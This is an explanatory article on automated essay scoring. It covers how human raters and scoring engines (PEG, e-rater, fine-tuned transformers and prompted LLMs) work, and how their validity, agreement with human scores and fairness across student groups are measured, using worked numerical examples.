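# Automated essay scoring in education: validity, fairness across student groups and human oversight

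## How does a machine score an essay?

Automated essay scoring is the use of a computer program to score student writing. State school tests, English-language tests, admissions tests and classroom software all use it. Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began work in December 1964 on what most histories treat as the first such program. The program that produces the score is called a scoring engine. One of the best known is e-rater, which belongs to Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests. ETS has used e-rater since 1999 and scores millions of essays with it. Essays are the longest kind of constructed response, the testing profession's term for an answer that the student writes rather than chooses from a list.

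Most engines exist to reproduce the scores that trained people would give, so it helps to know first what those people do.

### How people score essays

A writing test starts with a prompt, the question or task that students write about. The test's developers also write a rubric, which describes what a response must do to earn each score. Some rubrics have a single overall ("holistic") score, and others have a separate score for each of several traits. In Massachusetts, for example, scorers give an essay from grade 6, 7, 8 or 10 a score of 1 to 5 points for the development of ideas and 1 to 3 for standard English conventions, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education.

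Rubrics leave a lot of room for judgement. In a sample rubric from ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a 4 out of 5 goes to a "generally well-developed response that somewhat conveys meaning", and a 3 to one that is "obviously flawed but demonstrates competence in conveying meaning". Two sensible people could give the same essay different scores. Sample papers reduce this disagreement by showing new raters what a 3 or a 4 looks like on a given question. Senior scorers choose them from real student responses and agree on a score for each. ETS advises them to include different styles of answer at each score and some awkward cases, such as essays that wander off topic.

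Then the raters train. In Massachusetts they answer the question themselves, go through the rubric and sample papers, score and discuss a practice pack, and then score a qualifying pack. Anyone who fails the qualifying pack twice may not score that question. Qualifying can be hard. On Florida's state writing test in 2013, 155 of 230 candidates qualified to score grade 8 essays, but only 96 of 214 qualified for grade 4 and 103 of 283 for grade 10, according to the Florida Department of Education's *2013 Audit III Report*. The shortfall forced a second wave of training. Initial training for the same test took three days, according to an earlier audit, Buros' *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment*.

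Supervisors continue to check raters' work after they qualify. They can add essays with an agreed score to a rater's queue to see whether the rater gives the same score, or they can rescore some of the rater's essays themselves. Many programmes also use second readings. Massachusetts has two people score every high school essay separately. NAEP, the US government's national survey of school achievement, has sent only a sample of responses to a second scorer to check consistency, 5% in its large state samples.

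When two raters disagree, programmes commonly accept a difference of one point and get another rating if the gap is wider. They differ in how they use the extra rating. Suppose the first two raters give an essay a 2 and a 4, and a senior scorer then gives it a 4. A programme that averages all three ratings reports 3.3, while one that replaces the first two with the senior scorer's rating reports 4. The human score that an engine later imitates therefore depends partly on the programme's rule for handling disagreements.

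### Why testing bodies adopted engines

Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, call the cost and effort of scoring the greatest obstacle to using written answers in large-scale tests, where multiple-choice questions are much cheaper. Massachusetts alone scores over six million written responses. Speed also matters, especially in classrooms. By 2006, Criterion, ETS's web service for student writers, used e-rater to return a score and comments on a draft immediately, which a teacher with a hundred essays cannot do.

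The other attraction is consistency. Human raters get tired, their standards drift, and they differ from one another, while a fixed formula gives the same essay the same score every time. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024), a writing scholar's account, is critical of what engines leave out but accepts an older verdict that the technology is "reliable, efficient, fast, and cheap". "Reliable" here means repeatable, so an engine with a bad rule will apply it to every essay.

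Scoring engines still required some human scoring. At the time of Attali and Burstein's paper, the GMAT, a business school admissions test, used one human rater and e-rater, which took the place of a second human rater. People also had to score the essays that developers used to build the engine.

### Engines built on measured features

According to ETS, one algorithm extracts information from the essay and another turns that information into a score. In older engines, the information consists of "features", which are quantities that a programmer chose to measure.

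Page's Project Essay Grade (PEG) set the pattern for machine scoring. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page coined the terms "trin" and "prox". A trin is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about but computers could not measure, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can count that tends to accompany the trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

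Page's team took 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12 and had at least four teachers independently judge the overall quality of each. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each essay, among them commas, dashes, spelling errors and average word length. Average word length had a correlation of .51 with the teachers' judgements (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and the use of common words had a correlation of −.48. Whether the essay had a title had almost no relation to the judgements, with a correlation of .04. Page then used multiple regression, a standard statistical method, to find the set of weights on the 30 proxes that best predicted the teachers' judgements. The weighted proxes together had a correlation of .71 with those judgements.

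That figure might have overstated the program's accuracy, since the weights came from the same essays. So Page also took weights from one batch of 138 essays and applied them to 138 essays by other students. The computer's grades correlated with the teachers' grades about as well as the teachers' grades correlated with each other. Page acknowledged that the programs had "largely ignored order and sequence", so shuffling the sentences of an essay would have left most of the counts unchanged.

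#### A worked example

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that raters score 300 answers to a new question from 1 to 6, and the developers measure three features of each answer: its length in words, its errors per 100 words, and the average number of letters in its words. Regression chooses a constant and three weights so as to make this sum, taken over the 300 essays, as small as possible:

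(human score − predicted score)²

Say that the result is:

predicted score = −1.0 + 0.006 × words − 0.20 × errors per 100 words + 0.80 × letters per word

A new student hands in a 350-word essay with 14 errors (4 per 100 words) and an average word length of 4.5 letters.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −1.00 |
| Words | 350 | 0.006 | +2.10 |
| Errors per 100 words | 4 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
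| Letters per word | 4.5 | 0.80 | +3.60 |
| **Predicted score** | | | **3.90** |

The predicted score of 3.9 rounds to 4. If the student corrects half the errors, the prediction rises to 4.3, which still rounds to 4. If the student instead leaves the errors and adds 150 words of similar writing, it rises to 4.8, which rounds to 5. Changing a correct date to a wrong one leaves the prediction at 3.9, because the formula doesn't measure factual accuracy.

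The weight on length does not mean that the raters set out to reward length. It means that among these 300 essays, when errors and word length were equal, longer essays tended to have higher scores, perhaps because students with more to say write more. Education Week (1995), reporting on a revived version of PEG that researchers had tuned on 1,014 essays from a teacher-licensing test, noted the same tendency in raters generally. (Whether students can exploit it is another matter.)

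Regression predictions bunch towards the middle, which matters for very good and very bad essays. Suppose the human scores and the predictions both average 3.5, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.2 for the human scores and only 0.8 for the predictions. The developers can match the human spread by multiplying each prediction's distance from 3.5 by 1.5. The essay above moves from 3.9 to 4.1 and still scores 4. A weak essay with a prediction of 1.9 drops to 1.1, so its score falls from 2 to 1. Attali and Burstein made this adjustment in e-rater even though, as they acknowledge, leaving the scores bunched generally produces higher agreement with human raters. They wanted a machine used as a second rater to spread its scores as widely as the human rater does.

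#### From PEG to e-rater

The first version of e-rater fitted a separate regression for each question. *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique*, ETS's 1998 description of the system, calls the method "stepwise", meaning that statistical criteria determined which features to keep as well as how to weight them. This approach predicts scores well but is hard to defend. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett objected that both the features and their weights could change from one question to the next, with no theory of good writing behind the selection. The same feature could even raise scores on one question and lower them on another.

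Version 2, which Attali and Burstein describe, replaced a pool of more than 60 features with a fixed set of ten:

- Four are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics (spelling, for instance) and style. To find grammar errors, the program relies on counts of neighbouring pairs of words and parts of speech in a large body of edited prose, and searches student essays for pairs that occur much less often than those counts would lead one to expect.
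- Organisation and development come from a program that labels stretches of the essay as thesis, main point, support, conclusion and so on. The organisation feature measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph plan with three supported main points; a fourth main point earns nothing. Development is the average length of the labelled stretches.
- Two features concern vocabulary in general: how rare the words are and how long they are.
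- The last two compare the essay's words with those in sample essays on the same question. One records which score level the vocabulary most resembles, and the other how close it comes to the vocabulary of the best essays.

To produce a score, e-rater expresses each feature as a distance above or below the average essay, takes a weighted average and stretches the result as in the example. Organisation and development generally carried the most weight. The two question-specific vocabulary features, which come closest to measuring content, carried 15% of the weight on average. This fits the advice in ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* to use the engine for essays that raters judge on the quality of the writing, not on whether the claims are correct. The engine also flags off-topic essays for review. ETS has a separate engine, c-rater, for short answers where content counts. Its features include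 word sequences and keywords. In a history test, for example, one feature might be 1 if the phrase "Declaration of Independence" appears and 0 if it does not.

An engine of this type typically needs a few hundred human-scored essays per question. Customers who want e-rater to score their own question have to collect answers and have people score them before ETS can build the model. Developers can instead fit one "generic" model to many questions that share a rubric, leave out the question-specific vocabulary, and apply the model to a new question of the same sort. Attali and Burstein found that generic models did about as well as question-specific ones. This is convenient but a little unsettling, since it implies that the engine could score an essay without any information about the assigned topic.

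Feature-based scores are in principle the easiest to explain, because anyone with the formula can trace each fraction of a point to a feature, as in the table above. But vendors have often kept their features secret, and the number of features has grown. The current PEG combines more than 800 of them with deep learning, according to *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025), which makes its scores too complex to trace by hand.

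### Neural models fine-tuned on scored essays

A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. Researchers now commonly score essays with networks such as BERT and DeBERTa. These are transformers, a design that represents each word in a way that depends on the words around it. Their developers first train them on huge amounts of ordinary text. A scoring team then fine-tunes the general-purpose network by continuing its training on scored essays.

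In outline, the software cuts the essay into words and pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. A neural network then adjusts each list, layer by layer, according to the surrounding text, so that "bank" gets different numbers in an essay about rivers than in one about money. A final layer converts the result into a score. During training, the software compares this score with the human one and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this for each batch of essays and goes through the whole collection several times.

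The network learns which features of an essay help predict the training scores, without being told to count commas or look for a thesis statement. Its output can depend on word order and meaning, which Page's counts missed, but also on features that no rubric mentions.

The data needs are similar to those of feature-based engines, though researchers have tried using less data. The experiments in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) include BERT scorers fine-tuned on only 50, 100 or 200 essays. Most essays get middling scores, so a set of 100 may contain only a handful at the top and bottom of the scale. Plasencia-Calaña (2025) warns in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* that trained models tend to struggle with such rare scores.

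New questions are a weak point for scoring models. A fine-tuned model will return a score for an essay on any topic, but it is hard to know how far to trust that score if the model was not trained on the question. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) trained six separate DeBERTa models, one for each combination of question and trait, and never applied a model to answers from another question. Developers can instead train on a wider pool, as the current PEG does with past essays from the same grade band and on similar tasks. Some models do not receive the question as input. The BERT scorers mentioned above received only the essay text because the researchers wanted to compare the usefulness of different training essays.

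A neural network's scores are harder to explain than those from a weighted list of features. One workaround is to fit a second, simpler model to the network's scores, using features people can understand. The DeBERTa researchers did this, fitting the simpler model to the network's predictions rather than to the human scores because they wanted to explain the network. The method can show, for example, that the network's scores rise with sentence variety. But the simpler model only approximates the network, and where the two disagree, the student's score remains unexplained. Many trained models can at least attach a confidence figure to each score, which a testing programme can use to decide which essays people should read.

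A feature-based formula and a fine-tuned network both predict the score that the raters of the training essays would have given. If those raters penalized a certain kind of spelling mistake heavily, a successful engine will too. ETS warns that engines trained this way reproduce any biases in the human ratings.

### Large language models given the rubric

A large language model (LLM) is a much bigger network, trained on vast amounts of text, that writes text in response to instructions. The scoring team does not need to train a model. It writes a prompt (here, an instruction to the model) that contains the rubric and the essay and asks for a score.

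Plasencia-Calaña prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with an instruction that begins "You are an expert evaluator of student essays". The prompt specifies a holistic score in a fixed format so that ordinary software can extract it from the reply. This is "zero-shot" scoring because the model receives no sample essays. For a "few-shot" version, Plasencia-Calaña added two sample essays for each score, labelled with their scores, and the line "Let's think step by step", which prompts the model to write out reasoning. The model generates its reply, including the score, one fragment at a time, selecting each partly by chance from likely continuations, so the same essay can get different scores on different runs. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the scores more consistent.

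Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, point out that generative AI is appealing for high-stakes tests because it spares developers much of the work of designing features. They also note that a prompted LLM has not been trained to predict human ratings unless somebody fine-tunes it. Its severity comes from its general training and the wording of the prompt, and need not match that of a state's raters. Sample essays help to bring the two closer. Huang and Wilson used three LLMs to score 541 essays by third and fourth graders with three prompts. The first contained the task and the rubric, the second added a description of the role of an experienced rater of that age group, and the third added five scored samples. All three models came closer to the human scores with the third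 prompt than with the first.

An LLM needs a rubric and, at most, a few scored samples. It can score a new question the same day, but the testing body still needs human scores to check its accuracy. It also needs more computing power than the other engines.

Unlike the other methods, an LLM can explain a score in a paragraph of plain English that refers to the rubric. Plasencia-Calaña counts this as a strength. I would be wary of the explanation, or at least of what it is taken as evidence for.

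The reasons a language model gives for a score can affect it only if they come before the score in the reply. Even then, they are generated text, and a fluent explanation of why an essay's evidence is weak does not prove that the student lost the point for that reason.

An engine can also be both prompted and fine-tuned. The one in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) is Gemma-3-27B, an LLM that Google lets anyone download. The engine's developers put the full TOEFL rubric in the prompt, as one would with a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, but they also fine-tuned it on 480 human-scored essays from two questions. Like e-rater, it therefore predicts human ratings. The training examples paired each essay with only a score, such as 3.5, so the engine learned to return a score without a written explanation.

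## How is a scoring machine tested for validity and fairness?

Most engines predict the score that a trained rater would give, so testing bodies routinely compare the engine's scores with raters' scores. But a school that acts on a score needs to know more than whether a rater would have agreed with it. It also needs to know about validity, which measurement specialists define as the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. Scores that are good enough to help a student choose between two drafts might be far from good enough to decide who graduates, so nobody can validate an engine once for every purpose.

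### The validity argument

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that testers write out their reasoning, from the student's performance to the decision, as a chain of inferences, and then look for evidence for and against each one. Suppose a machine gives a student's essay 4 out of 5, and the school uses the score to put her in an advanced English class. The school is relying on four claims:

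1. The essay merits a 4 under the rubric.
2. She would get about the same score on another question, on another day or from another scorer.
3. The score reflects her writing ability, which is the construct (the ability that the testers want to measure).
4. Students with a 4 belong in the advanced class.

Carol Chapelle and colleagues divided the chain more finely, into six inferences, in a version they wrote for the TOEFL. Burstein and LaFlair (2025) describe this version in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* and stress that the inferences build on one another. If an engine is biased against a group, the argument fails even when the evidence for the later claims is good.

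An engine can go wrong at the start by giving an essay a score it doesn't merit. Suzanne Lane points out in *Validity, Fairness, and Technology-Based Assessment* (2023) that some of the engine's features may be poor measures of the qualities in the rubric. Even a sensible feature may not rise steadily with quality. Lane cites work by Foltz and colleagues on a measure of coherence, where the highest values may come from essays that repeat themselves. If the training essays come mostly from one group of students, the engine may favour that group's way of answering.

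Repeatable scores are not enough to show that results generalise, because a student might do much better or worse on a different question. A generic model is more likely than a question-specific one to work on new questions, though it may predict raters' scores less accurately. Generalisation across groups of students is also an issue. Lane says the measurement researcher Michael Kolen has called for a study in which developers would train one version of an engine on essays from one group, another on essays from a second group and a third on both, then check whether the scores are comparable.

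Even a stable score may reflect the wrong thing. Measurement specialists speak of "construct underrepresentation" when a test misses part of the ability it is meant to measure, and "construct-irrelevant variance" when the scores also depend on something else, such as typing speed. Barkaoui and Woodworth report the standard criticism that older engines could not measure the quality of an argument and measured organisation only indirectly. They cite a 2008 study by Shermis and colleagues in which content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variance in essay scores from Criterion, ETS's classroom service. An LLM can in principle respond to the argument, but somebody still has to check that its scores reflect it.

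One way to test validity is to compare machine and human scores with an independent measure, such as grades in a writing course. If human scores have a correlation of 0.5 with those grades and machine scores only 0.3, the human scores reflect something that the machine scores don't, even if the two agree closely on most essays.

How much scoring error is acceptable depends on how the score is used. An engine that scores everyone slightly too high does little harm in a classroom, but on a test with a pass mark it changes who passes. Classroom use needs separate evidence that students learn from the scores. Lane gives the example of a study by Mao and colleagues in which students who got feedback based on machine scores revised their scientific arguments and improved at writing them.

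Testing bodies use validity arguments to organise their evidence. *Complementing Human Judgment of Essays Written by English Language Learners* (Enright and Quinlan, 2010) presents the case for using e-rater as one of the two raters on a TOEFL writing task under four components of a validity argument, beginning with evaluation and generalisation.

### Three measures of agreement

Much of the published evidence concerns whether an engine gives the same score as a human rater would. Three statistics are standard for this comparison. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, which covers the engine that scores the state's school tests, uses all three.

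Exact agreement is the simplest:

exact agreement = essays with identical scores ÷ all essays

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes account of how far apart the two scores are and how much agreement would arise by chance:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores for the same essay) ÷ (average squared difference over all possible pairings of a human score with a machine score)

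QWK is 1 − Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σ*w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ, where *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of essays with human score *i* and machine score *j*, *E*ᵢⱼ is the share that random pairing would produce, and *w*ᵢⱼ is (*i* − *j*)². Because of the squaring, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The standardized mean difference (SMD) shows whether the machine is more generous or more severe on average:

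SMD = (average machine score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of the human scores

A positive SMD means the machine gives higher scores than human raters on average. Some programmes divide by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores instead.

Here are ten invented essays with scores from 1 to 5. The last row belongs to a "machine" that gives every essay a 3.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Average |
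|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Machine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Always 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The ordinary machine matches the rater on seven essays out of ten, so exact agreement is 70%. It is one point off on A, G and J, so the average squared difference is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. Over all 100 pairings of a human score with a machine score, the average squared difference is 1.9. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.3 ÷ 1.9, or 0.84. The mean human and machine scores differ by 0.1, and the human scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the SMD is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.09.

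Many studies also report agreement within one point. The machine that always gives a 3 reaches 80% on this measure without using the essays, because eight of the ten human scores are 2, 3 or 4. On a test where raters gave 95% of essays one of these middle scores, it would reach 95%. Its SMD is 0, the ideal value. But its QWK is also 0, which shows no agreement beyond chance, because the average squared difference is 1.2 both for the actual pairs and over all pairings. Such a machine gives the wrong scores to the weakest and strongest writers, who are often the ones the test was supposed to find.

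Simulations show the same weakness in less extreme cases. Yandi (2026), in *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring*, generated human and machine scores from 0 to 4 under 216 combinations of conditions, including some in which the machine's scores were compressed towards the middle. With 1,000 students, no overall bias and a lot of random error in the machine's scores, an average of 73% of scores were within one point of the human score, above the 70% that Yandi took as adequate. But average QWK was 0.58, just below Yandi's cut-off of 0.60.

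### Noise in the human scores

A single human rating depends partly on chance, which limits how closely any other score can agree with it. Suppose two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.80. An engine that always predicted the average rating from a huge panel would have a correlation of √0.80, or 0.89, with either rater. This is higher than the correlation between the raters because chance affects both raters' scores but not the panel average. So a machine can agree with raters more closely than they agree with each other without any special insight into writing. LaFlair and colleagues report that an early writing scorer for the Duolingo English Test had a kappa of 0.82 with the average human grade, compared with 0.79 between the graders.

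Researchers at ETS have proposed a statistic that allows for the luck, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the machine's scores with the "true score", meaning the average rating that an essay would get over many raters:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between machine score and true score) ÷ (variance of the true scores)

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is 1 if the machine predicts true scores perfectly and 0 if it does no better than giving everyone the average true score. Nobody can observe a true score directly, but a programme can estimate PRMSE if it has more than one human rating for a sample of the essays.

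PRMSE can be low even when the usual statistics look excellent. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) mentions a test question on which an engine had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. At the time of the paper, the field had no agreed pass mark for PRMSE.

### The usual thresholds

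There are widely used pass marks for the older statistics. They come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, three ETS researchers who were writing about engines that complement human raters on high-stakes tests:

- QWK between machine and human should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans.
- The overall SMD should be within 0.15 of zero, in either direction.
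- Within each group of students, the SMD should be within 0.10 of zero.

Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) give the tighter limit for groups in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* and credit it to the 2012 framework. They describe a larger value as a cause for concern that calls for further evaluation, so a scoring machine that exceeds the limit does not automatically fail.

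The standard is set at 0.70 because, as Casabianca and colleagues explain, a correlation of that size means that the machine's scores account for roughly half of the variance in the human scores (0.70² is 0.49). This is a modest standard, since if human scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1, a correlation of 0.70 leaves a typical prediction error of about 0.8 points.

The limit on the drop from human–human agreement makes the standard stricter when raters are consistent. If two raters reach a QWK of 0.90, the machine needs at least 0.80. If they reach only 0.60, the limit alone would allow a machine QWK of 0.50, but the machine must still meet the floor of 0.70. Assuming a human–human QWK of 0.90, the ordinary machine in the table above would pass with a QWK of 0.84 and an SMD of 0.09, though ten essays are too few to justify approving an engine.

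The framework that includes these thresholds covers five areas: how well the engine suits the purpose of the test, agreement with human scores, relations with independent measures, generalisation across tasks and test forms, and the consequences for students, including particular groups. To assess agreement, evaluators should first check the quality of the human scores, according to the summary in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026). Besides computing agreement statistics, they should identify the kinds of response the engine can't handle and simulate replacing human scores with machine scores to see how students' reported results would change.

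Few evaluations cover all five areas. Wilkens and colleagues tried to apply the whole framework to a French language test. They had 27,000 exam essays with two ratings each and another 961 with at least nine, but they had to leave out independent measures because they had none. LanguageCert, which runs language exams, has divided the validation of its writing engine into phases and assigned the study of differences between groups of test-takers to the third. This plan is open about what the earlier phases omit, but it also means that evidence on agreement comes well before evidence on fairness.

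Good overall agreement is very weak evidence of fairness. In some of the simulations, Yandi added 0.30 to the machine's unrounded scores for a random half of the students, on a scale where true ability had a standard deviation of 1. The machine still met the QWK standard about as often as it did without the change, if anything slightly more often.

### What counts as a fair score

Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, call a test fair if score differences come only from differences in the skills the test is supposed to measure. By this definition, an English test can be fair even though it favors people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet, because reading that alphabet is part of knowing English. A score difference caused by screen resolution, another of their examples, is unfair because screen resolution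 has nothing to do with the skill being tested.

There are three common ways to compare groups.

The group score gap is the difference between two groups' average scores from one scorer. The gap alone doesn't show bias, because the groups may have had unequal schooling and may really write differently.

The machine–human difference is the machine's score minus the human score on the same essays, averaged within each group. If it is zero for one group and −0.3 for another, the machine gives the second group lower scores than the raters do, on average. The standardized mean difference (SMD) for each group expresses this difference in standard deviations.

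In the comparison at equal ability, researchers check whether the machine gives the same scores to students from different groups who write equally well. Test developers have long used a similar check for individual questions, called differential item functioning (DIF) analysis. Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they match students on something else, often the human score.

These comparisons can give conflicting results. For example, raters might score essays from two groups of 100 students, giving every essay either a 2 or a 4. In Group A, 80 students get a 2 and 20 get a 4. In Group B, 20 get a 2 and 80 get a 4. The average human scores are 2.4 and 3.6, a gap of 1.2.

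Engine 1 pulls every essay's score towards the middle, regardless of group. An essay with a human score of 2 gets 2.4, and one with a human score of 4 gets 3.6. Engine 2 matches the human scores exactly for Group B, but in Group A it gives the weaker essays 2.1 and the stronger ones 3.6.

| | Engine 1 | Engine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group score gap (B minus A) | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Machine minus human, Group A | +0.24 | 0 |
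| Machine minus human, Group B | −0.24 | 0 |
| A minus B, students with a human score of 2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| A minus B, students with a human score of 4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Engine 1 narrows the gap between the groups, which some people would welcome. But it breaches the limit for group SMDs, because the average machine–human difference is 0.24 away from zero in both groups and the human scores have a standard deviation of 1. Yet two students with the same human score always get the same machine score, whichever group they belong to. Engine 2 reproduces the human gap, and its average machine–human difference is zero in both groups. But the best writers in Group A score 0.4 of a point lower than equally good writers in Group B. This doesn't show in the average because the other 80 students in Group A each gain a little.

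Loukina and colleagues found a pattern similar to Engine 1's when they simulated scoring models for a spoken English test, where the arithmetic is the same as for essays. They used responses from speakers of six languages, with human scores from 1 to 4. One model was simply the human score plus random noise, so it had no information about anyone's first language. It still underscored German speakers (SMD −0.13) and overscored Japanese speakers (SMD +0.11), because its predictions bunched towards the middle, while German speakers' human scores were unusually high, averaging 3.35, and Japanese speakers' averaged 2.29. When the researchers drew a sample in which all six groups had the same spread of human scores, every group's SMD for this model was between −0.02 and +0.02.

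Their data also include a counterpart to Engine 2, a model that ignored what test takers said and predicted scores only from their native country and the country where they took the test. This is a very unfair way to mark an exam, but the model gave each group roughly its own average, so first language explained only 0.2% of the variation in the difference between machine and human scores. An evaluator who looked only at raw averages would have missed the problem. Once the researchers took the human scores into account, first language explained a further 20.7%. The model also had very large group SMDs by their formula, which puts the machine and human scores on the same spread before comparing them.

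Comparing students at equal ability can make an accurate engine look biased, because a human score is a noisy measure of ability. Some students who get a 4 from one rater were lucky, and they make up a larger share of the 4s in a low-scoring group than in a high-scoring one. An engine that predicted true scores perfectly would therefore give the low-scoring group's 4s slightly lower scores on average than the other group's, and would look biased against the low-scoring group. Matching students on several ratings, or on other parts of the test as well, makes this less likely.

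An engine's scores might also be right on average for every group but much less accurate on individual essays from one group, which is a separate kind of unfairness. Loukina and colleagues cite work on criminal risk assessment by Berk and colleagues, who showed that, outside trivial cases, no system can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once. Somebody therefore has to decide which definition matters most for a given test.

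If a comparison reveals a difference between groups, developers next look for its source. When an engine uses measurable features, they can compare each feature's average value for students in different groups who received the same score. RSMTool, the open-source program that Madnani and colleagues describe, does this automatically. They demonstrated it on real essays with made-up data on the writers' first languages, and the grammar feature was lower for one language group at every score level. In real data, that would be a reason to check whether the engine was counting some harmless habit of those writers as errors.

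### Small groups

The groups that most need checking are often small. A state's evaluation sample may include tens of thousands of essays but only a few dozen by recently arrived speakers of a particular language.

Suppose that an engine has no bias and its differences from the human scores on individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.6, in units of the human standard deviation. For a group of 36 essays, the average difference has a standard error of 0.6 ÷ √36, or 0.10. The group's SMD will therefore fall outside the 0.10 limit by chance about one time in three, and among ten such groups, at least one will almost certainly do so. The test can also miss real bias, since a true difference of 0.15 will be measured as within the limit about 30% of the time. With 900 essays, the standard error falls to 0.02 and both errors become very rare.

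The straightforward remedy is to overrepresent small groups when collecting essays. Nesbitt and Quesen recommend this in *Machines Imitating Humans*, along with reporting separate results for every group in the technical report. But some groups are too small for overrepresentation to work.

*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) presents a statistical test that, according to its abstract, is robust to small samples and outperforms traditional approaches. The method combines two ideas that Zwick, Thayer and Lewis had already applied to individual test questions in *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection* (2000).

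One is empirical Bayes estimation, which uses the data from many comparisons to judge how large a true difference is likely to be, and then pulls each uncertain result towards what is typical. Suppose that true differences across many groups average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.05. In a simple version of the method:

adjusted difference = observed difference × 0.05² ÷ (0.05² + standard error²)

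Two groups, one of 36 essays and one of 900, might both have an observed difference of 0.16. For the smaller group, the adjusted difference is about 0.03, and the probability that the true difference exceeds the 0.10 limit is about 7%. For the larger group, the adjusted difference is 0.14 and the probability is about 98%.

The other idea is the loss function, which specifies how bad each kind of mistake is. If a testing body considers missing a real problem four times as bad as raising a false alarm, it should flag any group where the probability of a problem is above 20%, which here means the large group but not the small one. If it considers a miss twenty times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 5% and it should flag both. Choosing an ordinary threshold involves the same judgement, but the testing body doesn't have to state it.

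The adjustment can work against the students it concerns, because it assumes that a small group is probably much like the others. If an engine scores one small group inaccurately because its training essays included hardly any writing of that kind, the adjustment will make the problem look smaller than it is. No formula can substitute for more essays from that group.

### When the human scores are biased

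All of these comparisons except the group score gap take human scores as the standard, and the gap cannot distinguish bias from a real difference in writing. Measurement specialists call this the criterion problem. Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that their raters might have been biased, but set this aside for simplicity. Nesbitt and Quesen accept that comparing machine and human scores for each group is not enough if the raters who scored the training essays were biased.

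Using more raters averages out individual mistakes, but if most raters mark down the same dialect, the average will still include that penalty. PRMSE has the same limitation, because its "true score" is the average of what raters would give.

Lane argues that human scores need their own validity argument before anyone uses them to build a scoring engine. Researchers can ask raters to think aloud while they score, to find out whether they apply the rubric consistently to essays from different groups. They can also check whether human scores relate to other measures of writing in the same way for every group, although those measures may be biased too. Nesbitt and colleagues have built an index of features of African American English in student essays, which lets researchers test whether students lose marks for using those features.

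Checks that only compare an engine's scores with human scores can approve a biased engine and flag a fair one. Suppose raters take half a point off every essay from one group for no good reason, and the human scores have a standard deviation of 1. An engine that copies the raters perfectly has exact agreement of 100%, a QWK of 1 and an SMD of 0 in every group, and students with the same human score always get the same machine score. A testing body that applied the usual thresholds would approve this engine. It would flag an engine that gives every essay the score it deserves, because that engine's SMD in the marked-down group is +0.5, five times the limit.

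## How closely do machine scores agree with human scores?

Agreement depends largely on how developers built the engine. An engine trained on thousands of scored essays from a single test can come as close to the raters' consensus as an individual rater does, and sometimes closer. LLMs given only a rubric and perhaps a few sample essays usually agree less closely, and their results vary a great deal with the model, the prompt and the essays.

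### The Hewlett competition

The claim that machines score essays as well as people got wide publicity in 2012, when the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation funded a study of existing engines alongside a contest it sponsored, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). Education Week (2012) listed nine developers, including ETS and Pearson, whose software scored essays from a pool of 22,000 from six states. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner, who ran the study, concluded that the engines were "capable of producing scores similar to human scores". This conclusion carried some weight because, as Education Week noted, two groups of states were then developing new tests for the Common Core, a set of shared school standards, and both supported Hewlett's effort.

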